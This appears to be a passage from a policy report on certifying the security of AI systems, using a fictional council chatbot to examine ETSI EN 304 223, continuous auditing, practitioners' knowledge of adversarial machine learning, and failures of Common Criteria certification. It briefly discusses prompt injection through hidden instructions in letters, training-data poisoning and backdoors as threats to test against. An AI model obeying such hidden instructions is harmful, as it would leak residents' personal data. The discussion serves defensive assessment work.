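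ETSI says "regularly" could mean anything from continuous or weekly action for high-risk uses to quarterly or annual action for lower-risk ones. The council rates its own risk, so it also picks the interval.

These gaps are deliberate. The UK original, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos), leaves out how to verify conformity because standards bodies write separate specifications for that, and because the assurance and certification sector also has a role. The ETSI version leaves it out too, but doesn't explain why. A council could follow every chatbot example in the guide and still not know whether it conforms to EN 304 223.

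ETSI has written such a specification before, for internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal information security office, which says the device specification makes test results comparable. The office expects "IoT-experienced persons" to carry out the assessments, so the specification does not replace expertise. Devices are also easier to assess than language models. The device standard targets elementary attacks such as guessing a weak password, and a tester can check whether a device ships with one, but testers have no equally short list of ways to mislead a language model.

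### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the council signs its declaration in March, and in June the supplier replaces the model with a newer one that follows instructions more closely. The service may become more helpful, but the model may also be more likely to obey instructions hidden in a letter.

The disclosure policy and the logging are unchanged, and the inventory needs one new entry. But the test results are for the old model, and the council used them to show that the service withstands attacks and to decide which risks to tolerate. The list of permissions is still accurate, but the council assessed the risk of each one based on the old model's behaviour. The parts of the declaration that are still valid mostly had little to do with attacks on the model.

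ETSI does address updates, but the firmest duties fall on the council:

- Operators shall tell end-users in advance of their intention to update a model (5.2.3-4).
- Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3).
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2).
- Developers should help operators to evaluate changes, for example through preview access or versioned APIs (5.4.1-3).

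The supplier must notify the council of security updates, but it might not count a general upgrade as a security update. If it swaps the model without warning, the council can't tell residents beforehand. An assessor might call this a breach or decide that the council had no "intention" to communicate. Assessors could also disagree about whether a new model behind the same API counts as a new deployment, which would require fresh testing. EN 304 223 does not specify how long a declaration lasts or which changes end it.

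The council can partly protect itself through its contract by asking for a fixed version of the model, a notice period before the supplier retires it, and access to the replacement during that period. It can also name the version in its declaration and, when the model changes, suspend the declaration until the new model has gone through the same tests. If the supplier updates four times a year and each recheck takes a week, the council will spend about a month a year on rechecks for one declaration. Repeating old tests will miss attacks that only work on the new model, so each recheck also needs some new attacks.

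### Continuous auditing, step by step

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) replaces the single audit with automatic measurements that an organisation repeats for as long as the system runs. The method works with requirements from any source, including laws, ETSI standards, customer demands and internal policies. ETSI labels the steps A0 to A5.

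In step A0, scoping, the organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system into one document. If they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.

Step A1, operationalisation, turns each requirement into something a computer can measure. ETSI illustrates this with a fictional firm whose assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Because personal data could end up in the wrong place, the firm requires that answers and logs contain no readable personal data. Its metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, with a threshold of 0.5%. It schedules this measurement weekly and whenever it deploys a new model. Stakeholders review and approve these choices at the start, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

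The remaining steps form a loop. In A2, software gathers the evidence by running the scanner over the logs and a sample of outputs. In A3 it compares the result with the threshold, and in A4 it reports a status. The fictional firm measures 0.3% and its system is "conformant". In A5 the organisation corrects any failure, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked. A second fictional firm, which forecasts sales, uses an index to measure how far its recent data have moved from its training data. The index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the status changes to temporarily non-conformant and the firm plans to retrain its model within about a week. Updating the status this way is an advantage over the council's declaration in March, which would have stayed on the website unchanged.

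The weak point is step A1, where the council would have to choose its own thresholds for attacks because EN 304 223 contains none. The software would then apply that choice every week. In the ticket example, the requirement is "no clear-text PII" (personally identifiable information), but the threshold allows violations in one output in 200. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the firm's engineers documented 0.5% as an acceptable risk.

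This kind of threshold suits accidental leaks better than attacks. If the council's service gave 2,000 answers a week, it could leak personal data in ten of them and still conform. An attacker who obtained one resident's medical letter in one answer would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate. If the scanner missed half of the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. ETSI requires organisations to identify such sources of uncertainty but only recommends that they quantify the variation.

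The council would also need a more capable scanner than the fictional firm's, because the council's service is supposed to give residents their own personal data. To detect a leak, the scanner would have to compare every name and address in an answer with the identity of the resident who logged in.

### What a small council would need to run it

ETSI's mandatory prerequisites include monitoring infrastructure, a named owner for each system's risks, and the ability to turn broad requirements into machine-readable metrics. An organisation must also have in-depth knowledge of the algorithms in use, how the developer trained and validated the model, and how the system fits together. The council's team could learn its own system's architecture, but it cannot acquire in-depth knowledge of a model that the supplier keeps secret. Read strictly, this prerequisite excludes most organisations that rent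 a model through an API.

The council could pay a contractor to choose the metrics and build the measurements. Several councils with similar services could share the cost, since ETSI expects organisations to reuse this work across their own similar systems. Someone at the council would still have to understand the thresholds well enough to accept the risk. Under the self-assessment path, the council would measure the system, review the report and record the conformity status. ETSI requires the auditing party to be independent and objective, but under this path the council would be auditing its own system.

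ETSI also describes how a third party can read the evidence and reach its own conclusion, or an accredited certification body can monitor a continuous feed and renew or revoke a "living certificate". Even then, the council leads the choice of metrics and is responsible for the integrity of the evidence, so the outside body would have to challenge the 0.5% limit as well as check that the council stayed below it. ETSI allows for this by having the auditing party verify or formally accept the council's choices where applicable. Residents would struggle to raise the question, because the documentation ETSI suggests for end-users consists of public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety.

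The supplier's model changes would remain a problem. ETSI's approach is to start a new assessment whenever an organisation deploys a new model, which works for a firm that deploys its own. The council's software would not detect that the supplier had replaced the model in June, so the next check would be the weekly one, which would register the change only if the leak rate moved. ETSI's solution is for the supplier to publish its own assessment results through a machine-readable interface that the council's system can query automatically. Unless the supplier offers such an interface, or at least announces its changes, the council could keep reporting "conformant" every week for a service whose model it has never tested.

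## What the staff who deploy machine learning know about attacks on it

The council's team of six would need three skills to sign its declaration with good reason. It would have to recognise threats, such as instructions for the model in a neighbour's letter of objection. It would have to choose controls that work, such as limiting each search to the resident's own files. It would also have to judge tests, because a report of no successful attacks can mean that the service is secure or that the tester was poor. Researchers know a fair amount about how practitioners recognise threats, less about how they choose controls and very little about how they judge tests.

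### Four studies of practitioners

Four studies from 2020 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. For the earliest, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Sometimes one person did both jobs. The security staff it covered are the closest match in the four studies to the council's team.

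Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, asking each to draw how a machine learning project worked and mark where an attacker might strike. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed a larger group with an anonymous questionnaire. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, held interviews averaging 80 minutes to find out why so few people defend their models.

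| Study | Who took part | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees | No start-ups; 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 staff of firms with fewer than 200 employees | Nine of the 14 who described their education had a PhD; two multinationals refused to take part |
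| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries | Only five auditors; some people declined because they felt they knew too little |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers found through a freelancing site | Mostly young men |

Most of the participants build models for a living, so the results don't apply directly to IT, compliance or procurement staff, who probably know less about models and more about ordinary security. Attacks have also changed since these studies, and the lists that Siva Kumar and Grosse and their colleagues showed to participants do not include prompt injection, the attack that matters most for the council's chatbot.

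### Recognising a threat

Only five of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues studied said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware. In the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning and 34.5% about security, but only 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know that such attacks existed. These figures do not form a trend, because the researchers asked different groups different questions.

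The questionnaire figures are also self-reported, and people may be wrong about what they know. Bieringer and colleagues found that participants often switched from discussing attacks on models to discussing ordinary computer security without noticing. When asked about backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data, one person thought of malicious software libraries. Another started with misleading inputs and ended up discussing who held the access keys.

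Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or the means to attack their model. Such doubt can be reasonable. In the questionnaire, the most common reason participants gave for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach their training data, which would rule out many poisoning attacks if true. But Mink and colleagues describe an engineer whose doubt was mistaken. The engineer thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to mislead its models, but the company let outsiders query them, so an attacker could have sent altered inputs through the public interface.

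Staff can also report high concern about an attack without understanding it. As a check, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which altered training data would delete a model. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. An organisation that asks its staff how worried they are will therefore learn little about whether they would spot a real threat.

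A background in security may help more than one in machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. They found that concern about these attacks was associated with education or work experience in security. They found no such link for machine learning, but a sample of 12 is too small to rule one out. In the larger questionnaire, participants from IT security firms also rated three of the attacks as more relevant than other participants did. This is mildly encouraging for the council, whose team is at least used to thinking about intruders.

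### Choosing a control

Siva Kumar and colleagues got usable answers from 25 organisations, and 22 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, but the detailed findings and table both give 22.) Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Ten of the 28 rented machine learning as an online service, as the council does, and one of these respondents expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts also assumed that free software libraries from large technology companies were already hardened against attack. That assumption comes from ordinary software, where many people have usually looked for bugs in a widely used library. It fails for machine learning because the weakness is often in the model that the customer trains with the library.

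Practitioners tend to use the security controls they already know. Of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, 13 mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned a measure that makes attacks on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, some had a person check the data to improve its quality, without realising that this could also catch poisoned examples. An assessor whose checklist requires "defences against attacks on AI" could therefore miss useful measures in one firm and accept irrelevant ones in another.

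Mink and colleagues found that 20 of their 21 participants had never implemented a defence against these attacks. One participant, whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, was not very concerned because the security team would be the "first line of defense". But a security team that watches for intruders may not notice a client who extracts data through permitted queries. Several participants had little or no contact with their security team, and some thought defending the model was somebody else's job. Others cited deadlines, cost or a loss of accuracy. People working on financial models were particularly unwilling to accept lower accuracy.

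Questionnaire respondents who said they knew about the attacks also reported more security measures. These measures included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so a higher count shows more activity but not necessarily better choices. Grosse and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether people worried because they knew about the attacks or learned about them because they were already worried.

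### Judging whether a test was strong enough

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people, only one of whom reported testing a model for vulnerability to these attacks. Most of the others measured accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about how a model behaves when somebody tries to mislead it. Some tried unusual inputs, such as negative or very large numbers, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. None monitored a model in use for signs of attack.

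People who have never run such a test would probably struggle to judge someone else's, but none of the four studies tested this by giving participants a test report and asking whether it supported its conclusion. An engineer interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues came close to describing what a buyer needs. The engineer did not expect any system to be impossible to fool, but wanted to know "confidence levels and expected performance" and the worst possible outcome.

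The studies also leave open whether two people without specialist training would reach the same verdict on the same system. To find out, researchers could give several assessors the same evidence about the same chatbot and ask each of them whether it meets a given provision. They would then need to correct for chance, because assessors who pass almost everything will agree most of the time whatever the evidence. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

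κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors check 100 chatbots against the requirement to withstand attacks, and each passes 80. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the chatbots. If they agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A scheme could truthfully advertise 74% agreement between its assessors even though their verdicts depend largely on who is assessing.

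Two of the studies report kappa for a different task, in which two researchers independently sorted participants' words into categories. Bieringer and colleagues reached 0.71 for their interview transcripts. In the questionnaire study, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 for participants' reasons for rating an attack as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers were specialists who had agreed their categories in advance, over several rounds of work, yet they still differed fairly often. These figures do not measure how well security assessors agree, but generalists working from a one-sentence provision would have much less to guide them.

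Agreement between assessors would not be enough. If two compliance officers both believe that a login page protects the model from manipulation, they will pass the same insecure systems and have a perfect kappa. A useful trial would therefore have to include systems with known flaws, so that the organisers could count wrong verdicts as well as conflicting ones.

### What organisations reported in 2025 and 2026

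More recent surveys cover ordinary businesses, including those that only buy AI. Between August and December 2025, researchers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Among the businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had practices for managing its security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. The figures for charities were similar.

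A survey for the government by IFF Research (2025) found that nearly half of businesses that used AI or planned to had no security practices specifically for AI. This is a better result than the breaches survey gives, perhaps because the samples and questions differed. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, the research aimed to find out which technologies businesses used, how they protected them and what they planned to do. Both surveys therefore measure how common security practices are, but a business could answer "yes" because it has a policy, even if none of its staff understand it.

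Other answers in the breaches survey suggest that this is a real possibility. Each organisation's respondent was the person it named as most responsible for cyber security, yet 18% of businesses did not know whether they adhered to ISO/IEC 27001 or to Cyber Essentials, the government-backed scheme for basic security controls. Only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. EN 304 223 relies on that kind of review when an organisation rents its model.

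Some small organisations manage the risk by keeping the AI simple. One business told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. Such a firm may need far less expertise than the council, whose service reads medical letters.

### Training staff and giving them better guides

Training is the most obvious remedy for the lack of knowledge, and it probably works best for teaching staff to recognise threats. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted to learn more as soon as they heard that models could be attacked. Even after a definition and some examples, several participants misunderstood what an attacker would need or which defences would work, and it took a detailed discussion to correct them. Their employers' security courses dealt with passwords and fraudulent emails. Three participants had come across attacks on machine learning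 at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence.

Kakkad and colleagues tried a more practical method. They built two "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which players solve a security puzzle by carrying out an attack, and had university students poison a model's training data. The students' survey answers suggested that the exercise held their interest, but the study does not show whether they could later tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

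Guides are more useful for choosing controls, as long as readers can turn the advice into something they can install. Participants told Mink and colleagues that research papers were hard to follow and harder to apply, and many said they would look for defences in the tools they already used. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed giving programmers examples of code that does and does not meet security guidance. ETSI could do the same for evidence by publishing one file that meets a provision and one that does not. Two generalists would be more likely to agree if they could compare the council's file with both examples than if they had only the word "withstand".

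Neither reply helps much with judging tests, because assessors learn to do this mainly by running tests and seeing what the tests miss. Most deploying organisations will have to hire someone with that experience.

### Hiring specialists

In the breaches survey, 44% of the smallest businesses already had an external cyber security provider, and outside consultants and providers were the most common source of security advice. These consultants and providers may be no better trained in attacks on models than their customers.

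Few firms specialise in AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK market, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or under £2 million each on average. Independent providers made up a relatively small part of the total. The roadmap uses "assurance" broadly, for any way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so probably even fewer firms can attack a language model competently.

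Many more people could learn to do it. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people work in cyber security, with a shortfall of around 3,800. The government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 cyber security firms, 20% more than a year earlier. A defence contractor interviewed by Mink and colleagues thought an adequate in-house team would need three or four very expensive people and cost millions of dollars a year. A district council could not pay that, but it could afford a specialist for a few days, especially if it shared the cost with other councils.

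The council then has to choose a good specialist, which requires some of the knowledge it is trying to buy. The government recognised this difficulty. In its summary of the roadmap, the law firm Burges Salmon puts quality first among the four challenges, because AI systems and the ways of assuring them are still developing and the standards to apply are unclear.

The UK government's main answer was a plan to build an assurance profession. It promised to bring together a consortium to work towards this, write a framework of the skills that assurance requires, and create a fund for new assurance methods. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), professionalising a field usually brings training or certification, and sometimes codes of conduct and membership bodies. BCS, a professional body for people in IT, expected the consortium to produce a code of ethics and a skills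 framework in its first year, with professional certification to follow. BCS has an interest in the plan and says its own recommendations appear throughout the roadmap.

It makes sense to decide what candidates should know before creating a qualification, since examiners can't assess them fairly otherwise. But this leaves early buyers without a qualification to look for, and the government that made the plan has since left office. A written exam could show that candidates can list the attacks in a catalogue, but a qualification would also have to show whether they can judge a test. Examiners could check this by giving them a report on a system with a known flaw that the testers had missed, and asking what was wrong with the testing.

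The government could also rely on accreditation. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems. That should help buyers judge whether an organisation manages its AI properly, but the council needs someone who can attack its chatbot to test it.

Until better signals exist, the council can check a tester's skill with little expertise of its own. It could set up a copy of the service with invented residents and deliberately leave one permission too wide, without telling the testers. If they miss the fault, their report of no successful attacks is very weak evidence that the service is secure. If they find it, the council learns that they looked carefully for that kind of fault, though they could still miss a subtler one that the council would not know how to plant.

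## Common Criteria and the flaws found in certified products

Unlike the council's declaration, the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the product standard that Graydon and Kelly criticised, involves outside laboratories, government oversight and published reports. More than 5,000 products have passed since the late 1990s. Researchers have found serious flaws in some of them, which shows that buyers cannot fully rely on a certificate even when specialists do the work.

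### How a product earns a certificate

The vendor first chooses the target of evaluation, which is the product, or part of a product, that the evaluators will examine. The vendor describes it in a document called the security target, which lists the threats, the security functions that counter them, and assumptions about how customers will use the product.

Many vendors start from a protection profile, a template for a class of product such as smartcards or firewalls. Anyone can propose a profile, and the companies whose products it covers often do. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sponsored the latest profiles for security chips, according to *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), an announcement from Eurosmart, the digital security industry's trade body.

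The vendor also chooses how closely the evaluators examine the product. Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added requirements from a higher level. The level describes the depth of the examination, so a product can reach a high level on a narrow target and still be insecure as a whole.

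Next, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory licensed by the national certification body, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The laboratory tests the product, studies its documents and reports to the body. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate, normally valid for five years, and publishes it with the security target and a summary of the evaluation. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

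The assumptions in the security target can decide the result. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. That probably left the camera's network interface untested. A chatbot vendor could likewise assume that every document the chatbot reads is trustworthy, and the evaluators would then have no reason to test for instructions hidden in documents.

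Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates only up to a limited assurance level. BSI (2026) certified an Infineon smartcard chip at EAL5 with additions, but the certificate is recognised under the arrangement only up to EAL2. The same document also certifies the chip under EUCC, the European Union's successor scheme, at the assurance level "High". A commercial laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, carried out the evaluation, which still used the Common Criteria.

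### What the Ware report wanted certified

Most of these ideas go back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, in which a task force under Willis Ware examined how several people could share a computer that held classified information. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares the report's proposals with later practice.

Ware proposed three kinds of certification. Design certification would establish that the safeguards in a model of computer worked as intended. Installation certification would check that those safeguards were present and working in the equipment on site, and that the organisation's procedures and administration supported them. Recertification would follow periodically, "as indicated by operational circumstances". Ware also wanted the inspectors to be technical experts acting for the authority responsible for the system, which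 stood to lose if the system failed.

The Orange Book, the US government's evaluation standard, kept part of this plan. From 1985 to 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products itself for the government departments that would use them. But an evaluation could take two or three years, and products were often out of date by the time they passed. European governments instead let vendors arrange evaluations with commercial laboratories, and the Common Criteria adopted this model in the mid-1990s. It was faster and spread the cost, but it made the vendor the laboratory's customer.

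Murdoch and colleagues class both the Orange Book and the Common Criteria as design certification. Neither covers the system an organisation installs, such as the council's chatbot with its case files and permissions. An installation certificate would cover those, and the supplier's change of model in June would be a clear reason to recertify. However, Ware's plan needed expert inspectors at every site, and a defence department could supply them more easily than a council can.

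### Payment terminals without a certificate

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two of the terminals most widely used in Britain for paying by bank card and PIN, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. APACS, the UK banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico terminal after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation. The protection profile for that evaluation required the terminal to resist or detect any device added to capture PINs. One of several ways to meet Visa's rules was for the protection to cost an attacker more than $25,000 per terminal to defeat.

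Both terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but the card details and the PIN travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, on a line that an attacker could reach. The researchers tapped this line with tools as simple as a paperclip. Anyone who recorded the data could make a copy of the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw cash. With the owner's consent, the researchers repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop.

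The evaluators had missed a weakness that came from several decisions by different organisations. The banks had chosen cards that could not encrypt the PIN, saving perhaps $1 a card, and cash machines still accepted magnetic stripes. Someone who checked only the terminal's tamper switches might find that they all worked and still miss the weakness. Drimer and colleagues also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements, so the laboratories may have had an impossible task. If so, they should have failed the terminals or challenged the requirements.

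The Ingenico terminal then turned out to have no Common Criteria certificate to withdraw. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the scheme in the UK, explained that the terminal was "evaluated" and not "certified". A licensed laboratory had examined it, but no national body had reviewed the laboratory's work. APACS had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report and refused to name the laboratory, so nobody could discipline it. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a set of questions and answers about their work, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report that APACS would not revoke its approval and that the terminals were to stay in service.

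GCHQ did not object to suppliers calling a product "Common Criteria Evaluated" when it had been evaluated but not certified. Yet one of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banking industry tell a court that a terminal was "certified". Buyers of AI systems could face the same problem with EN 304 223, because a supplier can truthfully say its product was "assessed against" the standard even if no independent body reviewed the assessment.

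### The ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA library

Unlike the terminals, chips made by Infineon had been through the full process. The chips were used in identity cards, among other products. In 2017 researchers showed that Infineon's software library generated weak keys for RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data with a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the owner keeps secret. The flaw, which they called ROCA, let an attacker work out the private key from the public one.

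The flaw was within the scope of certification, because the certificates for the affected chips listed the RSA library, including its version number, as an optional part of the product. The evaluators had therefore accepted a library whose main purpose was to produce strong keys without noticing that the keys were weak.

Estonia's experience shows how hard it was to use the certificates once the flaw was known. In June 2017 EU governments received an incident memo that originated with an Austrian health-service provider. It described a weakness in a cryptographic library and named two vulnerable products, neither of which was Estonia's identity card. The Estonian government did not learn that the card was affected until the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use it to vote online.

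Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection through the public certificates. They identified the chips inside the two products in the memo, then found more than 100 other certificates that referred to those chips. They still missed the Estonian card, because it used a different chip with the same library. They found it only by starting from every chip that contained the faulty library version, which required understanding what the products had in common.

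The public record does not include the reason a certificate ended, so an outsider cannot tell whether the issuer withdrew an affected certificate because of a flaw or let it expire. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that issuers publish the reason.

### EUCLEAK and its 80 evaluations

A second flaw in Infineon's library lasted longer. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK, an attack on the library's implementation of ECDSA, a common method of digital signing. The time one calculation took varied slightly with a secret number, and an attacker with the chip in hand could detect the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attacker could then recover the private key and clone a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. The attack requires a few minutes of physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. NinjaLab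 therefore advises people to keep using affected keys, which still protect them against the much more common threat of fake login pages.

NinjaLab wrote that the vulnerability went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the highest-level Common Criteria evaluations. Roche's conference slides, *EUCLEAK* (2025), support the figure of about 80. They list 41, 19, 16 and 1 certification reports for four families of Infineon chips, 77 in total. There were also 27 reports on smaller changes.

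The 77 reports cover only 18 chip models. Many of them probably renewed or extended earlier certificates, and laboratories can reuse earlier results, so the count does not mean that a separate team attacked the library for each report and failed to find the flaw. Missing the flaw still reflects poorly on the evaluations, because the chips had passed the strictest level of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, which is meant to cover attackers with physical access to the chip.

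After EUCLEAK, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips corrected with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI's list of certified products, *Zertifizierte Produkte*, dates two of them to October 2024. BSI told heise online that manufacturers would inform their own customers where necessary, and that customers might have to manage the risk in products that could not be updated. In heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI states that German identity documents do not combine the affected chips with the affected library.

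Roche reported in March 2025 that Infineon had made no public statement and that he knew of no corrected version for the oldest of the four families. BSI (2025) certified a family of Infineon chips with four optional versions of one library. Roche lists three of these versions as affected and one as corrected. The accompanying guidance may restrict how customers use the older versions. A buyer cannot tell from the certificate number alone which version is in the product.

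### How a flaw passes from one certificate to another

A company that builds a smartcard on a certified chip does not need to have the chip evaluated again. It only has to show that the card uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires. This saves money and encourages companies to use components that specialists have examined, but one mistake can then affect many certificates.

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped these connections in *Chain of trust*. Their software searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products and found 2,712 references. They labelled 400 of these by hand and used them to train a model to distinguish references to reused components from references to a product's own earlier version. The model was right roughly nine times in ten.

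About 62% of smartcard products relied on another certified component, compared with 3% of other products. In November 2023, the ten most relied-on products affected 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. Over the whole period, an Infineon chip with the library affected by the ROCA vulnerability had the widest reach, with 77 other products depending on it directly or indirectly.

A flaw in a component does not always affect a product that depends on it, because the product may not use the faulty function. In a manual check of 15 groups of connected products, the dependent product used the referenced one as a whole component in 170 of 245 cases (69%). In those cases, a critical flaw in the referenced product would probably spread to the dependent one. The check excluded the largest group, of 707 products, because of its size.

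Some national bodies try to limit the risk by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. About 1% of Dutch certificates appeared to break this rule, compared with 23% of German ones, though some reassessments may be unpublished. Four certificates ended together after somebody discovered a vulnerability, and the evaluation results were then reused to issue new certificates quickly. In some cases, vendors responded to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the flaw. That can be reasonable for a part that nobody can update, but the buyer gets a valid certificate that no longer covers the weak part.

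Researchers could draw this map only because Common Criteria documents are public and refer to each other by number. The council's inventory under EN 304 223 records the same kind of dependency, including the supplier's model, but the council does not have to publish it. If someone found a flaw in a widely used language model, outsiders could not use declarations of conformity to find out which public services it affected.

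### The record of all certified products

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because they are serious, so they are poor evidence about the typical certificate. For a 2023 study of the whole record, Janovsky and colleagues collected the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software extracted details such as the assurance level, then matched product names and versions with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US public catalogue of known flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 products and found that 89% were correct.

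Researchers found at least one known vulnerability in 362 certified products, and 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. About 59% became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public, but the certification documents rarely show whether the vendor had fixed them.

The study then tested whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or milder flaws. It counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid, and measured severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no association and −1 when stricter requirements always go with fewer or milder flaws.

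| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of configuration management (which items the vendor tracks) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management capabilities (how well it tracks them) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
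| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

Products that underwent stricter evaluation therefore tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The authors call the association with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The study also cannot show that stricter evaluation caused the difference, because vendors who pay for it may already write better software, and their products may be simpler.

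The software found a matching entry in the database's product list for only 13% of certificates, and it counts an unmatched product as having no known flaws, so the true number of known flaws is probably higher. The study also left smartcards out of this analysis because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database. It had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smartcards, one of them ROCA. The best statistical evidence in favour of the Common Criteria therefore omits the products that usually get the strictest evaluations, including the kind of chip in which ROCA and EUCLEAK occurred.

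The study also examined 25 updates to certificates for products with known vulnerabilities. One told customers to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another, issued three years after the original certification, fixed three flaws that were public before it. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the certificate's scope, for reasons given in a report that is not public.

### Who pays and who bears the loss

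The security engineer Ross Anderson and his co-authors argue that such failures follow from the way certification is paid for. They reason that buyers cannot judge security for themselves, so good products struggle to earn a higher price and bad ones drive them out. A certificate should solve this problem by showing buyers which products are good.

Under the Common Criteria, vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Anderson and Fuloria argue in *Certification and Evaluation* that each vendor will look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, and that laboratories will compete by lowering their standards. Murdoch and colleagues add that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. National bodies could stop this by revoking licences, but Anderson and his co-authors knew of no case where one had.

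Anderson and Fuloria suggest that governments avoid punishing laboratories because doing so would damage confidence in the scheme. In the late 1990s the UK objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, because it thought them insecure. French industry had an English laboratory evaluate its protection profile. The UK then had to accept the result or cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted.

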